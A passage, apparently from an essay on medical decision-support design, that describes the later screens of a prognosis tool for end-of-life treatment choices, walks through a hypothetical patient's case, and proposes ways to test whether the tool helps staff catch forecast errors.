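| 4. The tool's forecast | Shows the chances, the range, the number of similar patients and how the tool counted deaths, or explains why it has no forecast | The developer for the model, and the hospital's safety lead for checking it on local patients |
| 5. The options | Lists comfort care, a time-limited trial and continued treatment, with evidence for and against each, and lets anyone add another | The physician |
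| 6. What the choice depends on | Explains in words which values would favour each option, and whether the answer changes within the forecast's range | The ethics committee for the method, and the physician for explaining it |
| 7. The decision | Records the choice and the reasons for it, including why the physician accepted or rejected the forecast | Whoever has legal authority to decide, and the physician for explaining the decision to the family |
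| 8. Objections | Asks whether anyone disagrees, and delays any withdrawal of treatment during a review | A senior physician from outside Ana's team |
| 9. Follow-up | Compares the forecast with what happened, and schedules a call to the family | The safety lead, who reports errors to the developer |

Suppose Ana's daughter describes the remark about the nursing home on screen 2, but answers "I don't know yet" when the nurse asks whether Ana would have found any value in a severely disabled life. The physician puts Ana's chance of independence at 30%. The tool then shows 20%, with a range of 16% to 24%.

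Because of the gap, he reads the note on how the tool counted deaths and realises that its forecast may be too pessimistic. Screen 6 shows how the difference affects the decision. At 20%, continuing is better only if a severely disabled life would have had some value for Ana. At 30%, continuing is better even if she would have thought such a life no better than death, but not if she would have thought it much worse.

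They choose a two-week trial. The physician records his doubt about the forecast as his reason, and the safety lead asks the developer to investigate. The trial gives them time to learn more about Ana's condition and to ask her friends what she thought about disability. But Ana may suffer during those two weeks, and her daughter may still face the same choice at the end.

Nine screens would be far too many for a frightened relative to work through alone. The physician and nurse should operate the tool, talk the daughter through most of it, and give her a short printed summary to take home. In an emergency, the team would skip the tool and treat Ana first.

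The measures could also interfere with each other, and the trial by Everett and colleagues showed that a sensible precaution can backfire. Before relying on the tool, the hospital should compare it with ordinary family meetings. It could give staff practice cases with errors planted in the forecasts and count how many they catch. It could then ask real families whether they understood the options and felt free to disagree. If staff using the tool caught no more errors than staff without it, the hospital should redesign the tool or stop using it.
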